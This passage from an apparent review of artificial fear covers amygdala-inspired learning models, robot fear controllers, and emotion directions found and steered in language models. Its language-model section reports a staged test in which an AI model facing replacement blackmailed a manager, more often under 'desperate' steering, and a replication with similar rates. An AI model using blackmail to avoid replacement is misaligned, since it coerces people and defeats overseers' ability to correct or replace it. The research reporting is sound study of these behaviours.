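Extinction brings the response almost to zero but leaves V unchanged. When the shocks return, W shrinks by 40% at each pairing, so V drives the response again. The response reaches 0.77 after three pairings, compared with about six the first time. Animals also relearn faster than they first learned. A single Rescorla–Wagner weight cannot reproduce this faster relearning, because extinction erases the association stored in it.

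Unlike a DQN, a learner built this way would keep its record of danger through a long safe period. The record would not prevent the next accident, because the response after extinction is only 0.07, and an agent that acted on it would take the risk again. The record helps after one new shock, which raises the response to 0.42, compared with 0.28 after the very first shock. The protection also depends on each cue having its own weight, like the entries in a table.

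When Morén disables the orbitofrontal part, the model still learns fears but can no longer suppress them, which he compares to the behavior of patients with frontal-lobe damage. The model may not match animals as closely as this suggests, because rats with an inactivated orbitofrontal cortex have still stopped responding to a cue that no longer brought a reward. However, that experiment concerned food, not fear.

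The model also reproduces blocking, in which an established cue prevents an animal from learning about a new one. Suppose a siren already predicts a shock perfectly, so that A equals R. If a flashing light now accompanies the siren, R − A is zero and the light's weight stays at 0.1. This avoids redundant learning, but a robot with such a system would barely fear the light if the siren failed.

Morén's model cannot learn that two things are dangerous only in combination. His example is a moving car and a child playing in the street, each harmless without the other. The model's response to both together is the sum of its responses to each, which are both zero. Morén later added a part for the hippocampus that supplies information about context, so that the orbitofrontal part can suppress a fear in one setting but not in another. The extended model still could not handle effects that depend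 on timing.

Duggins and Eliasmith (2024) returned to more detailed biology in *A scalable spiking amygdala model that explains fear conditioning*, which models the separate nuclei of the amygdala with simulated neurons that fire in pulses. Learning between the nuclei accounts for conditioning, extinction, generalisation and renewal (the return of an extinguished fear in a different setting).

### From a model of fear to a general controller

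Morén's model evaluates cues but does not choose actions. He proposed using its output as the reinforcing signal for a separate learning algorithm, such as Q-learning. That arrangement would resemble intrinsic fear, with the amygdala model in place of the fear model.

In 2004 the control engineer Caro Lucas and colleagues introduced BELBIC, short for "brain emotional learning based intelligent controller", which uses the model's output directly as the command to a machine. The designer computes both the cue and the "emotional" signal R from ordinary engineering quantities, such as the difference between a motor's actual and desired speeds. The equations allow this because none of their terms represents harm. Morén calls R generic, and it can represent a reward as well as a shock.

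The simplest case shows what the equations then do. Suppose a motor is running too slowly by an amount e, and the designer uses e as the only cue. The output is

(V − W)·e

This is a proportional controller, which corrects an error in proportion to its size. Its gain, the strength of the correction for a given error, is V − W. If the designer sets R to 0.8e, V slowly climbs towards 0.8 and stops there, so the emotional learning finds a number the designer has already chosen. Practical versions combine several cues and let R depend on other things, such as the effort the machine is using, so the gain can adapt to conditions the designer didn't specify.

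Such a controller may work well, but it keeps little of fear beyond a way to raise a gain quickly and restrain it when it overshoots. In conditioning, the cue warns of harm. Here the cue and the event are both calculated from the same error at the same moment, so the cue gives no warning. A large R, which represented a strong shock in the original model, now produces a stronger control action. The controller also uses its judgement of the situation directly as its action, whereas the model kept the two separate.

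Engineers have continued to model controllers on this part of the brain. In 2021, Rubio Scola, García Carrillo and colleagues presented *A neuromorphic control architecture inspired by the limbic system* at a major control conference. The limbic system is the group of brain structures that includes the amygdala.

### Learning which sounds and situations precede harm

Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues designed their 2012 model to let NAO, a small humanoid robot, learn which sounds come before something painful. The model splits incoming sound into 24 frequency bands and passes it through thalamus, cortex and amygdala groups of ten units each, as in Armony's network. They added a 40-unit network for the prefrontal cortex, which holds a brief memory of recent sounds and predicts the amygdala's output. The difference between the actual and predicted output plays the role of dopamine, a chemical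 messenger, and controls how fast the connections change.

The model was tested in simulation, with artificial tones and background noise at the level measured in the researchers' laboratory. It first received 300 random tones so that its units could specialise. In the next 300 trials, four paired a 6 kHz tone with a simulated pain signal, and the rest used random tones without the pain signal.

Before conditioning, the amygdala's output for any tone was below 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards, the 6 kHz tone alone raised it to about 0.1. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues call this response weak but consistent and suggest amplifying it to trigger a protective movement. One pairing in 200 trials was enough to produce some conditioning.

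Amplification would also magnify the model's mistakes. The model responded more to tones between 5.1 and 5.5 kHz than to the 6 kHz tone that had been paired with pain, because 6 kHz falls on the border between two frequency bands and the tone's energy is split across both. In training, the tone came only about 43 milliseconds before the painful signal. The model's response does not depend on that delay, but a real robot would need a much earlier cue to get out of the way. The model could not yet reproduce extinction. The researchers also did not compare it with anything simpler, such as one Rescorla–Wagner weight for each frequency band, so the test shows that a brain-like layout can learn from noisy sound but not that the layout helps.

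In *Neurocomputational Mechanisms for Adaptive Self-Preservative Robot Behaviour*, Navarro Guerrero (2016) argues more broadly that designers had focused on protecting people from robots and had given most robots little ability to protect themselves, even though a robot that avoids damage is also safer for the people around it.

Danger more often lies in a sequence of events, none of which is alarming by itself, than in something signalled by a single tone. A companion robot might have no reason to fear a child, a ball or a staircase, but good reason to move when a child with a ball runs towards it at the top of the stairs. *A Situation-Aware Fear Learning (SAFEL) Model for Robots* (Rizzi Raymundo, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) describes a system designed for such patterns. An amygdala module learns to detect threats, a hippocampus module builds a description of the robot's situation from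 events over time, and a working-memory module links the two. The robot can then associate a whole situation with a negative or positive signal, which the researchers compare to fear and confidence.

SAFEL addresses the combinations that the simple Morén–Balkenius model cannot handle. It also ran on a real robot, which learned to predict an unpleasant event from the situation that led up to it, showing that the robot could acquire context-dependent fear. This result does not establish whether such a robot would suffer less damage over months in a home, which is harder to test.

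### A learned amygdala that adjusts a planner

In 2025 Andrea Usai and Alessandro Rizzo at the Politecnico di Torino used the amygdala idea to steer robots past obstacles. Their design follows the direct route from thalamus to amygdala, which neuroscientists call the "low road". In *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation* (Usai and Rizzo, 2025), a filter stands for the thalamus, a reinforcement learner for the amygdala, and a predictive controller for the brainstem and cerebellum, which carry out movements. The learner is SAC, a standard algorithm that was also a baseline in the SAGE driving tests.

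A predictive controller simulates possible movements a short time ahead, picks the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out the first step and then plans again. An engineer normally fixes the weight of each part of the cost in advance. In the Turin design, the learned amygdala changes those weights as the robot moves, based on the robot's sensor readings.

An invented example shows why this is useful. Suppose the cost of a route is its length plus w/d, where d is its smallest distance from an obstacle and both length and d are in metres. A direct route is 10 metres long and passes 1 metre from the obstacle, while a detour is 12 metres long and comes no closer than 3 metres.

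| Obstacle | w | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 1 | 11.0 | 12.3 | Direct route |
| Moving forklift | 6 | 16.0 | 14.0 | Detour |

A learner that sets w to suit the obstacle avoids two problems. The robot would pass too close to the forklift if w were fixed at 1, and would make needless detours round boxes if w were fixed at 6.

In simulation, Usai and Rizzo compared their controller with standard predictive controllers and with artificial potential fields, which steer a robot as if obstacles pushed it away. They report that theirs adapted better to fixed and moving obstacles of different risk levels and needed less computation. In one scenario with several types of moving hazard, their robot stayed about 3.1 metres from the dangerous objects, according to Politecnico di Torino's *Robots that learn to fear for better risk assessment*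 (2025). Two conventional designs came as close as 30 and 80 centimetres.

An engineer could get the larger distance from a conventional controller by raising a fixed weight, so the distance alone is not an advantage. The adaptive part is useful only if the robot also takes short routes past harmless objects. The result on mixed risk levels is therefore more important.

A practical advantage of the Turin design is that the predictive controller keeps enforcing the task's constraints while the learned part adjusts priorities. With a fear penalty in Q-learning, by contrast, a bad fear signal can distort everything the agent learns. The Turin design resembles the brain less closely than Armony's network does, though. SAC shares no internal structure with the amygdala, and its label describes only its position between the sensors and the movements.

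Usai acknowledges that the controller is highly reactive and suits quick, short-term decisions. The team is working on a counterpart to the slower route through the cortex, and is considering using language models for the planning, specifically ones that can also process images.

### Emotional association in an image network

While the robot models used tones or obstacle readings, *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Leem, Keil and colleagues, 2026) tested conditioning in a network that processes photographs. VGG-16, an image-recognition network with fixed weights, stands in for the visual cortex. Its output goes to a small "valence module", inspired by the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex, that rates how pleasant an image is from 1 to 9. A shortcut carries early visual features directly to this module, much like the direct route in Armony's network.

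The researchers first trained the network on 21,876 video frames with human ratings and then on a standard set of emotional photographs. Its ratings of new images from the two sets correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.40 and 0.44. They then showed it striped patterns beside photographs, always pairing stripes at 45 degrees with one of 22 very unpleasant photographs and stripes at 135 degrees with one of 22 very pleasant ones. The network had to predict the photograph's rating. Afterwards they showed it the stripes alone. They repeated the whole experiment ten times.

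| Stripes | Rating before | Rating after, same position | Rating after, other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45°, paired with unpleasant photographs | 5.37 | 2.31 | 3.03 to 3.95 |
| 135°, paired with pleasant photographs | 5.48 | 8.01 | 6.07 to 7.10 |

The stripes took on the emotional value of the photographs. The effect spread to stripes at similar angles and weakened with distance from the trained angle, as it does in people. When the researchers shuffled the photographs' ratings, the stripes acquired no value, and when they swapped the pairings, the network learned the reverse. The network could also learn from the spacing of the stripes, but not from their contrast.

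The network probably learned about the stripes because its predictions from the photographs were imperfect, and the stripes, which were a perfect guide, could reduce the remaining error. Had those predictions been perfect, blocking might have prevented this learning, since the photograph beside the stripes would already have given the network the answer.

The network learned much more slowly than an animal does. If each of the 100 training rounds covered every photograph, the network was shown each set of stripes with an emotional photograph 2,200 times, whereas a rat can learn to freeze at a sound after four pairings with a shock.

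Without the shortcut, the network failed to learn the association. Leem and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion depends on several pathways in the brain. The evidence is weak, because Lowe and colleagues found that a simpler network did not need a second route. The shortcut's layers also carried almost no emotional information. A classifier that used their activity to tell pleasant from unpleasant photographs was right about 51% of the time, compared with 83% for the last layer of the valence module.

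Conditioning also changed how the network represented the stripes. A classifier trained on the network's activity before conditioning could tell the two angles apart every time, but it did no better than chance on the activity after conditioning. Leem and colleagues conclude that an emotional code had overwritten the original one. Some information about the angle must have survived, since the network still gave the two patterns opposite ratings, and a new classifier trained on the later activity might well have found it. But any other part of a robot that relied on the old code would have stopped working. In the Morén–Balkenius model, by contrast, a new association changes only the weights of the cues that are present, not how the cues are represented.

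## Fear representations in language models

Designers built a fear signal into most of the agents covered so far, but large language models, the networks behind chatbots, come to represent fear without being designed to. They first learn to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, mostly written by people. A frightened character in a story behaves differently from a calm one, so a network that represents the character's fear can predict the next words better. Further training teaches the model to play a helpful assistant, and what it learned about characters carries over to that role.

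Unlike the penalty in intrinsic fear, this representation is not subtracted from a reward. Experiments can test whether it affects the model's behavior.

### Finding a direction and steering with it

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A concept such as fear often corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

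Researchers can find a direction by comparing averages. Suppose the list of activations had only three numbers, which averaged (2, 5, 1) for stories about frightened people and (1, 3, 1) for stories in general. The fear direction is the difference, (1, 2, 0). To measure fear in a new passage, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A passage with activations (3, 4, 2) scores 3 + 8 + 0 = 11, and one with (1, 1, 2) scores 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

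A high score doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running. Adding half of the fear direction to (1, 1, 2) gives (1.5, 2, 2) and raises the score from 3 to 5.5. If steering changes the model's output in a way that adding other vectors of the same size does not, the direction probably influences behavior. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when researchers stop adding the direction.

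### The "afraid" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. To find an emotion's direction, they averaged the model's activations across that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They used only activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They also removed patterns that were prominent in unemotional dialogues.

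Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test of whether the directions respond to meaning. Researchers wrote messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain, and varied only the dose. The summary reports that as the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" direction became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" direction became less active.

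In another version, the user felt great and wanted more of the drug. The "terrified" direction was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, but only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context. The user was equally cheerful in both messages, so the difference reflected the danger, not the user's mood.

This is a different kind of signal from an agent's estimate that it is about to crash. The danger here was to the user, and the same directions also respond to the emotions of fictional characters. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal that tracks one speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, but found no convincing evidence of one.

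Steering with the "afraid" direction changed the model's answers. When asked how an unspecified man felt, it described him as trapped and desperate. When asked about its own feelings, it answered more vaguely that it could not fully grasp the question. A similar direction, taken from dialogues, made it respond to a greeting with a plea for help. A separate direction for the other speaker's fear made it reassure the user.

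Fear did not simply make the model more careful. In tests where users made implausible claims, steering with "afraid" made the model's replies harsher, and its effect on flattery and undue agreement varied with the strength of the steering. Related emotions had opposite effects on caution. In one staged scenario, an early version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the manager responsible. It did so in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with "desperate" and none with "calm". Suppressing "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and the model then expressed few moral reservations, so some unease may restrain a model.

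Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not show the model feels anything. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behavior modelled on human ones. Researchers who study animals similarly distinguish defensive responses from felt fear.

Other researchers have found similar directions in smaller models with public weights. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and again found emotion directions that responded to implied emotions and to numbers such as doses. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma4-31B, found almost identical directions for "afraid" and "scared", with a similarity of 0.974, where 1 means the same direction.

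The evidence that steering changes behavior is weaker in that replication. Gemma blackmailed in 86% of 100 unsteered runs, 89% of runs with "desperate" added and 82% of runs with "calm" added. Differences of three or four points could easily arise by chance in samples of that size. The project did not test steering with fear.

### Adding fear to a building inspector

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used a fear direction to correct a model that reported too few hazards. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, processes both images and text. It assessed buildings after earthquakes from photographs and tagged each one green (inspected), yellow (restricted use) or red (unsafe). Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 were unsafe. The model tagged 10 of the unsafe buildings red (27.0%) and none of the other 28.

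Zhou computed the fear direction from photographs of everyday scenes that people had labelled by emotion. The direction was the difference between the average activations for 211 frightening scenes and 211 neutral ones, in three of the model's later layers. Zhou first screened out images of disasters, war and structural damage, because a direction derived from scenes of collapsed buildings might simply have detected rubble. This removed 45% of the frightening images. Zhou also set the steering strength to half the measured difference before testing it on any buildings.

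With the fear direction added, the model tagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings red (75.7%), an increase of 49 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). Subtracting it eliminated red tags. Adding a random direction of the same size produced two more correct red tags and adding a happiness direction produced one more, but neither change was statistically significant.

The steered model issued 38 red tags, of which 28 were correct and 10 were false alarms. Fear therefore raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 10 in 28, or 36%.

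### Sensitivity and criterion

A detector can find more hazards either by distinguishing them better from harmless cases or by requiring less evidence before raising the alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements, measures these separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the detector separates dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence it requires before reporting danger. For example, a smoke alarm may have high sensitivity because it distinguishes smoke from steam, but still react to burnt toast because its criterion is low.

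If H is the share of dangerous cases that the detector reports and F is its false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. A positive c means the detector is biased against reporting danger, and a negative c means it is biased toward reporting it.

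A false-alarm rate of zero would make z infinite, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For the unsteered model this gives

H = 10.5/38 = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.594

F = 0.5/29 = 0.017, so z(F) = −2.115

d′ = −0.594 + 2.115 = 1.52

c = ½ × (0.594 + 2.115) = 1.35

The table gives the same measures for other conditions, with counts that follow from the reported rates.

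| Condition | Unsafe buildings found, of 37 | False alarms, of 28 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower threshold for red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
| No steering, accurate descriptions supplied | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |

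Fear lowered the criterion by 1.5, making the model much more likely to report danger. It did not raise sensitivity, so the model was no better at telling which buildings were dangerous.

The steered model still made fewer mistakes on this test, correctly sorting 46 of the 65 buildings into unsafe or not, compared with 38 before steering. More than half of the buildings were unsafe, so the extra red tags were usually right. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 buildings in a town were unsafe. At the rates in the table, the unsteered model would find 27 of them without a false alarm. The steered model would find about 76, but would also wrongly tag about 320 others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm comes from missing a hazard compared with closing a usable building.

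The apparent fall in sensitivity is much less certain than the change in criterion. If the unsteered model had wrongly tagged one building, its d′ would have been 1.03, the same as with fear added, but its criterion would still have been 1.11. Zhou also interprets the result for subtracted fear as a loss of sensitivity, but sensitivity cannot be estimated when a model issues no red tags, and the d′ of −0.11 comes entirely from the correction.

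### Would a lower threshold do the same?

A simpler remedy is to leave the model unsteered and issue a red tag at a lower estimated probability of danger. When Zhou lowered the threshold until the unsteered model also issued 38 red tags, that model found 25 unsafe buildings and had 13 false alarms. Zhou argues that steering is the better method. It may be, but a difference of three buildings is weak evidence.

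In theory, moving the threshold should not affect d′, but d′ fell from 1.52 to 0.53. The formula assumes that the evidence for each group of buildings follows a bell curve of the same width, which may not hold, and the sample is small. Either way, comparing the steered and original models at very different thresholds does not reliably measure a change in sensitivity.

Zhou also argues that the original problem was the model's reluctance, not its perception. The last row of the table suggests that both mattered. When Zhou replaced the model's descriptions of the damage with accurate ones, the model found 23 unsafe buildings instead of 10, still with no false alarms. That is more than half of the gain from fear, which did cause false alarms, but the model still missed 14 unsafe buildings.

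### What the steering changed

The model first writes a structured description of the building from the photographs, then chooses a tag based on that description, similar past cases and a set of inspection rules. Steering only during the description stage produced 94% of the increase in detection, while steering only during the tagging stage added one correct red tag.

This complicates the comparison with a frightened person who raises the alarm more readily on the same evidence. In the second stage, which tested this with evidence fixed word for word, fear had almost no effect. The system's overall criterion shifted because the descriptions changed.

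Adding fear and subtracting it both raised the average severity reported in the descriptions, even though the final tags moved in opposite directions, so the change in the descriptions was not a simple exaggeration of damage either. With fear added, the model named the same type of construction as before for only 27 of the 65 buildings, so steering evidently also disturbed details unrelated to danger.

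Individual "fear neurons" did not explain the effect. Zhou identified 256 units whose removal reduced the model's recognition of frightening scenes by 13 percentage points but barely affected its recognition of other emotions. Removing or amplifying these units changed the number of unsafe buildings the model found by only one. Units can therefore help a model recognise fear in pictures with little effect on its judgements of danger in other tasks.

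It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to fear. The happiness result rules out a general effect of emotion, but Zhou had no working comparison with another negative emotion. The intended comparison, sadness, failed because every positive strength made the model label almost all the emotional photographs as sad. The fear direction could therefore represent unpleasantness as much as threat.

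The comparison with random directions is also weak, because Zhou tried only one at the main test's strength. Five more at twice that strength added at most four correct red tags, compared with 23 for fear, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The result comes from one model and 65 buildings. Some of the buildings were damaged in earthquakes that also appear in the data from which the system retrieved past cases. The replications on Llama and Gemma did not test hazard judgements. Zhou calls for tests with a second model, a different collection of emotional images and other hazards, such as floods and fires.

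## How closely artificial fear matches animal threat systems

Adding a fear direction made a language model report more hazards, as a frightened person might, but mostly by changing how it described the damage. An artificial signal can resemble animal fear in one respect and differ in others, so each property needs its own comparison.

### Fast learning and inborn fears

Animals can learn some dangers from a single event. A rat that tastes a new flavour and falls ill, even hours later, will then avoid that flavour. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that then became ill avoided the flavour, whereas rats that received shocks avoided the lights and clicks. Psychologists use the term "preparedness" for this readiness to link certain cues with certain harms.

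Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka argued in 2001 that primates are prepared to fear things that threatened their ancestors, such as snakes. Mineka and Michael Cook had shown laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys reacting with terror. Monkeys that saw this reaction to a snake came to fear snakes, but monkeys that saw videos edited to show the same reaction to flowers did not come to fear flowers. The evidence in people is weaker. Early experiments found that conditioned responses lasted longer for pictures of snakes and spiders than for neutral pictures, but a 2018 review by Fredrik Åhs and colleagues found that most experiments of this kind showed no such difference.

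Some fears need no learning. In *A Computational Model of the Evolution of Antipredator Behavior*, Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues cite trout that reacted to a predator's smell although their line had not met that predator for 15 generations. Other species have to learn which animals to fear. *The neural circuits of innate fear* (2016) proposes that separate circuits handle different kinds of immediate threat, but that the brain uses shared systems to remember them.

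An agent's inborn knowledge usually comes from its designer, who at least defines which events count as harm. Some designers also specify the warning signs. SAGE's small ground vehicle had a hand-written penalty for being near obstacles, and the fear field starts with a list of unsafe states.

In Pacella and colleagues' experiment, the knowledge came from evolution instead. As in their other experiment with simulated robots, the robots evolved to sample objects before settling on a strategy, but only when the objects were either all safe or all dangerous. Robots that evolved with a mixture of both did not, and they scored much lower.

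None of the agents covered here has preparedness, a built-in tendency to learn about some cues faster than others. A designer could add this easily. Suppose a robot uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.6 for approaching objects and 0.1 for wall posters, and keeps a separate prediction of harm for each. After two collisions with both present, the prediction is 0.84 for the approaching object and 0.19 for the poster. If posters did signal danger, however, the robot would need 22 collisions to bring the poster's prediction to 0.9.

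Learning speed varies widely among the artificial systems. A shield that stores fatal actions in a table learns from one catastrophe, but only about that exact situation. The image network with a valence module needed thousands of pairings.

### Caution, freezing and flight

Animals respond to danger in different ways as it gets closer. Fanselow and Lester proposed in 1988 that the response depends on how imminent contact with a predator seems. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (Smith, Markowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes three modes of defence in rats and matches each to a human state.

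| Threat | Typical response | Matching state |
|---|---|---|
| Possible, but not detected | Fewer and larger meals, cautious approach | Anxiety |
| Detected | Freezing, often in a corner | Fear |
| In contact or about to be | Jumping, struggling, screaming | Panic |

Rats showed the cautious mode in experiments where they had a safe nest and a feeding area with rare, random shocks. They made fewer trips for food but ate more on each. For example, a rat could eat 20 grams in four meals of 5 grams instead of ten meals of 2 grams. When shocks became more frequent, the rats ate less and lost weight. This happened at about the shock rate that also produces freezing, so the same harm can produce caution or freezing depending on how likely it is.

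When a rat freezes, it often moves to a corner or beside an object first and then holds still. Stillness helps because movement attracts a predator's attention and can trigger an attack.

*A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses* (2026) tracked mice as they switched from freezing to flight. The mice heard two different sounds in a row, then received a shock. They froze mainly in the first three seconds of the first sound and ran more as the shock approached. The sounds themselves may have contributed to this switch, since *When Silence Breaks* (2025) reports that mice treat louder sounds as more imminent threats.

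Prey also flee from further away when a predator approaches quickly. This makes sense if the time until the predator arrives matters more than its distance. A predator 10 metres away moving at 2 metres a second arrives in 5 seconds, while one 20 metres away moving at 10 metres a second arrives in 2.

Surroundings also affect whether an animal flees or freezes. According to *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* (2026), mice tend to run from an expanding dark disc overhead, which mimics a diving bird, and to freeze when a small dot moves across, which mimics a cruising one. They freeze more if they have no refuge, and they quickly learn that the disc is harmless.

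People show a similar gradient. Mobbs and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while a virtual predator that could give them a real shock chased them through a maze. As the predator got closer, activity shifted from the front of the brain towards the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that controls escape. *The ecology of human fear* (2015) traces the idea of such a gradient back to Darwin. Other researchers have since applied the three modes to nematode worms.

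Most artificial fear lacks this range and only makes the agent avoid something more or less strongly. An agent would need to know how near a danger is to vary its response, but intrinsic fear discards this information by labeling states one step and five steps before a crash both as 1. Brain-SAD comes closer with its emergency policy, which accounts for both distance and closing speed, and SAGE changes its response by calling in an expert. The social robot Maggie learned to leave or stay still, but its fear signal did not measure how near the danger was.

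Copying the animal responses themselves would often be a mistake. A rat can hide from a cat by staying still, but a car that stops in a junction may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

### Context

Because no two encounters with danger are identical, an animal has to generalise from past ones while using its surroundings to judge whether a cue means danger now (Asok, Kandel and Rayman, 2019, *The Neurobiology of Fear Generalization*). Wood frogs react more strongly to a predator at the time of day when they learned about it. Young cichlid fish respond to a weaker alarm odour if they have recently smelled strong ones.

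The brain regions involved in fear include the hippocampus, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. Mavrych, Riyas and Bolgova (2025), in *The Role of Basolateral Amygdala and Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Fear*, reviewed 32 studies and found connections in both directions between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex can therefore take part in fear in more than one way, and a model in which it only suppresses the amygdala omits some of these.

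A neural fear model can use context if its input contains the relevant information. Sanchez and colleagues' agents got this information from short image sequences. SAFEL also describes the events leading up to harm, but the Morén–Balkenius model needs an added part to use context.

### Extinction and the return of fear

Extinction does not erase the original fear. Mark Bouton and others showed this by bringing extinguished fears back. A rat that learns to fear a tone in one box and loses that fear in another will often fear the tone again when returned to the first box (renewal). Fear can also return after a delay (spontaneous recovery) or after a shock without the tone (reinstatement).

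Bouton's explanation is that the rat has learned two things about the tone, and the context determines which one applies. What it learned during extinction depends more on the context than the original fear does. This protects an animal that moves between places, because a tone that is harmless in one box may still mean danger in another.

Ordinary tabular Q-learning does not keep an extinguished fear association, because new experience overwrites the old estimate. The Morén–Balkenius model keeps the association and relearns the fear quickly, but its suppression of the fear never weakens with time, so it does not show spontaneous recovery. Duggins and Eliasmith's spiking model of the amygdala reproduces renewal.

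Intrinsic fear can produce a partial kind of extinction. Its danger buffer never discards an example, so if the algorithm also stores later safe visits, the fear score settles at

share of danger buffer / (share of danger buffer + share of safe buffer)

If one corridor accounts for 10% of each buffer, an accurate fear model gives it a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. For the score to fall to 0.1, the corridor would have to fill 90% of the safe buffer. The old examples remain, as an animal's memory does, but they keep the score raised in all circumstances instead of bringing it back in particular ones.

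Animals differ in how much weight they give to older experience, so an engineer who wants to copy animal fear has to choose which animal to copy. Pacella and colleagues cite experiments in which fathead minnows matched their response to their latest experience with a predator instead of averaging over earlier ones. This would correspond to a learning rate of 1 in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

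In the 1950s, Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a shock. Many dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the experimenters had switched the shock off. A dog that always jumps in time cannot discover that the shock has stopped.

Wild prey have a similar problem, because a place with no visible predators may still be unsafe. Pacella and colleagues cite a proposal that only an internal signal of security can end a defensive response. Defence that lasts too long leaves less time for feeding and other activities. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* (2026) lists persistent avoidance among the excessive responses that may contribute to anxiety disorders.

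Like animals, artificial agents can be kept away by false alarms from the evidence that would correct them. But the mechanism may differ. Trained animals often show fewer signs of fear as they continue to avoid a threat, whereas in intrinsic fear the model's score for the avoided place stays high.

An agent could use a separate safety signal to decide when to stop defending itself. Brain-SAD's "calmness" doesn't quite provide one, because the system calculates it from 1 − F, where F is fear. If all four constants are 0.5 and calmness and nervousness both start at 0.5, calmness always equals 1 minus nervousness and adds no information. Different learned constants can make the two change at different speeds, but neither contains independent evidence of safety.

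### Learning fear from others

The monkeys in Mineka and Cook's studies had to recognise another monkey's reaction and connect it with the object that caused it. None of the agents covered here works out the cause of another's fear.

The Blocker, SAGE and the vicarious conditioning system all depend on someone else's judgements, corrections or labels. McDuff and Kapoor's driving agent is closest to the monkeys, because it learns from pulse responses that nobody has to label.

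### Bodily arousal

Fear changes the body as well as behavior. When an animal freezes, its heart slows down. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* (2026) describes the same pattern in people. Researchers test for it by measuring people's heart rate and how much they sway on a pressure-sensitive platform. Freezing seems to help a person assess the threat and prepare to act.

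A single arousal number that rises with danger would not capture the differences between animals' responses to threat. *Acting upon threat* (2026) reports that the heart can slow even while the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for exertion, becomes more active. This happens when danger is uncertain and the person may still be able to avoid it. If contact is inevitable, an animal may fight, flee or enter tonic immobility, a deep stillness with little capacity to respond. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* (2025) describes tonic immobility as a last defence after freezing, flight and struggle have failed.

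Faizan, White and Dey (2026) model bodily responses to threat in *A Conductance-Based Amygdala Model of Threat Processing in Anxiety and Depression*. When the voltage of a simulated amygdala neuron exceeds a threshold, the neuron's output drives simulated heart rate and blood pressure. The threshold starts at −55 millivolts. Perceived stress lowers it, while coping capacity and prefrontal control raise it. The model is meant for monitoring people's mental health, so it does not choose actions.

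Agents with fear signals mostly lack such preparation, though it could help them. Some ordinary cars already prime their brakes when a collision looks likely, which shortens the delay if they have to brake.

### Properties against systems

The table compares five of the systems.

| Property | Intrinsic fear | SAGE | Brain-SAD | Morén–Balkenius | Maggie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from few harmful events | In a simple game | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
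| Inborn fear of certain cues | No | In the small robot | Approaching vehicles | No | No |
| New kind of response as danger nears | No | Expert takes over | Emergency policy | No | No |
| Uses context | If the input shows it | If the input shows it | If the input shows it | With an added part | Little |
| Extinction | Partial | By relearning | By relearning | Yes, with fast return | None |
| Avoidance outlasts danger | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Chooses no actions | Yes |
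| Learns from others | No | From an expert | No | No | No |
| Bodily arousal | No | No | In name only | No | No |

The Morén–Balkenius model matches animals most closely on extinction, but it does not choose actions. The driving systems can respond in more than one way, though they lack a comparable memory of extinguished fears.

### What "fear" refers to

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the word "fear" applies even to rats. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that it should refer only to the conscious experience. He proposes calling the circuits that detect threats and control the body's responses "defensive survival circuits", and renaming fear conditioning "threat conditioning". In his view, a threat triggers these circuits and the feeling of fear along separate paths, so the feeling does not cause bodily responses such as freezing.

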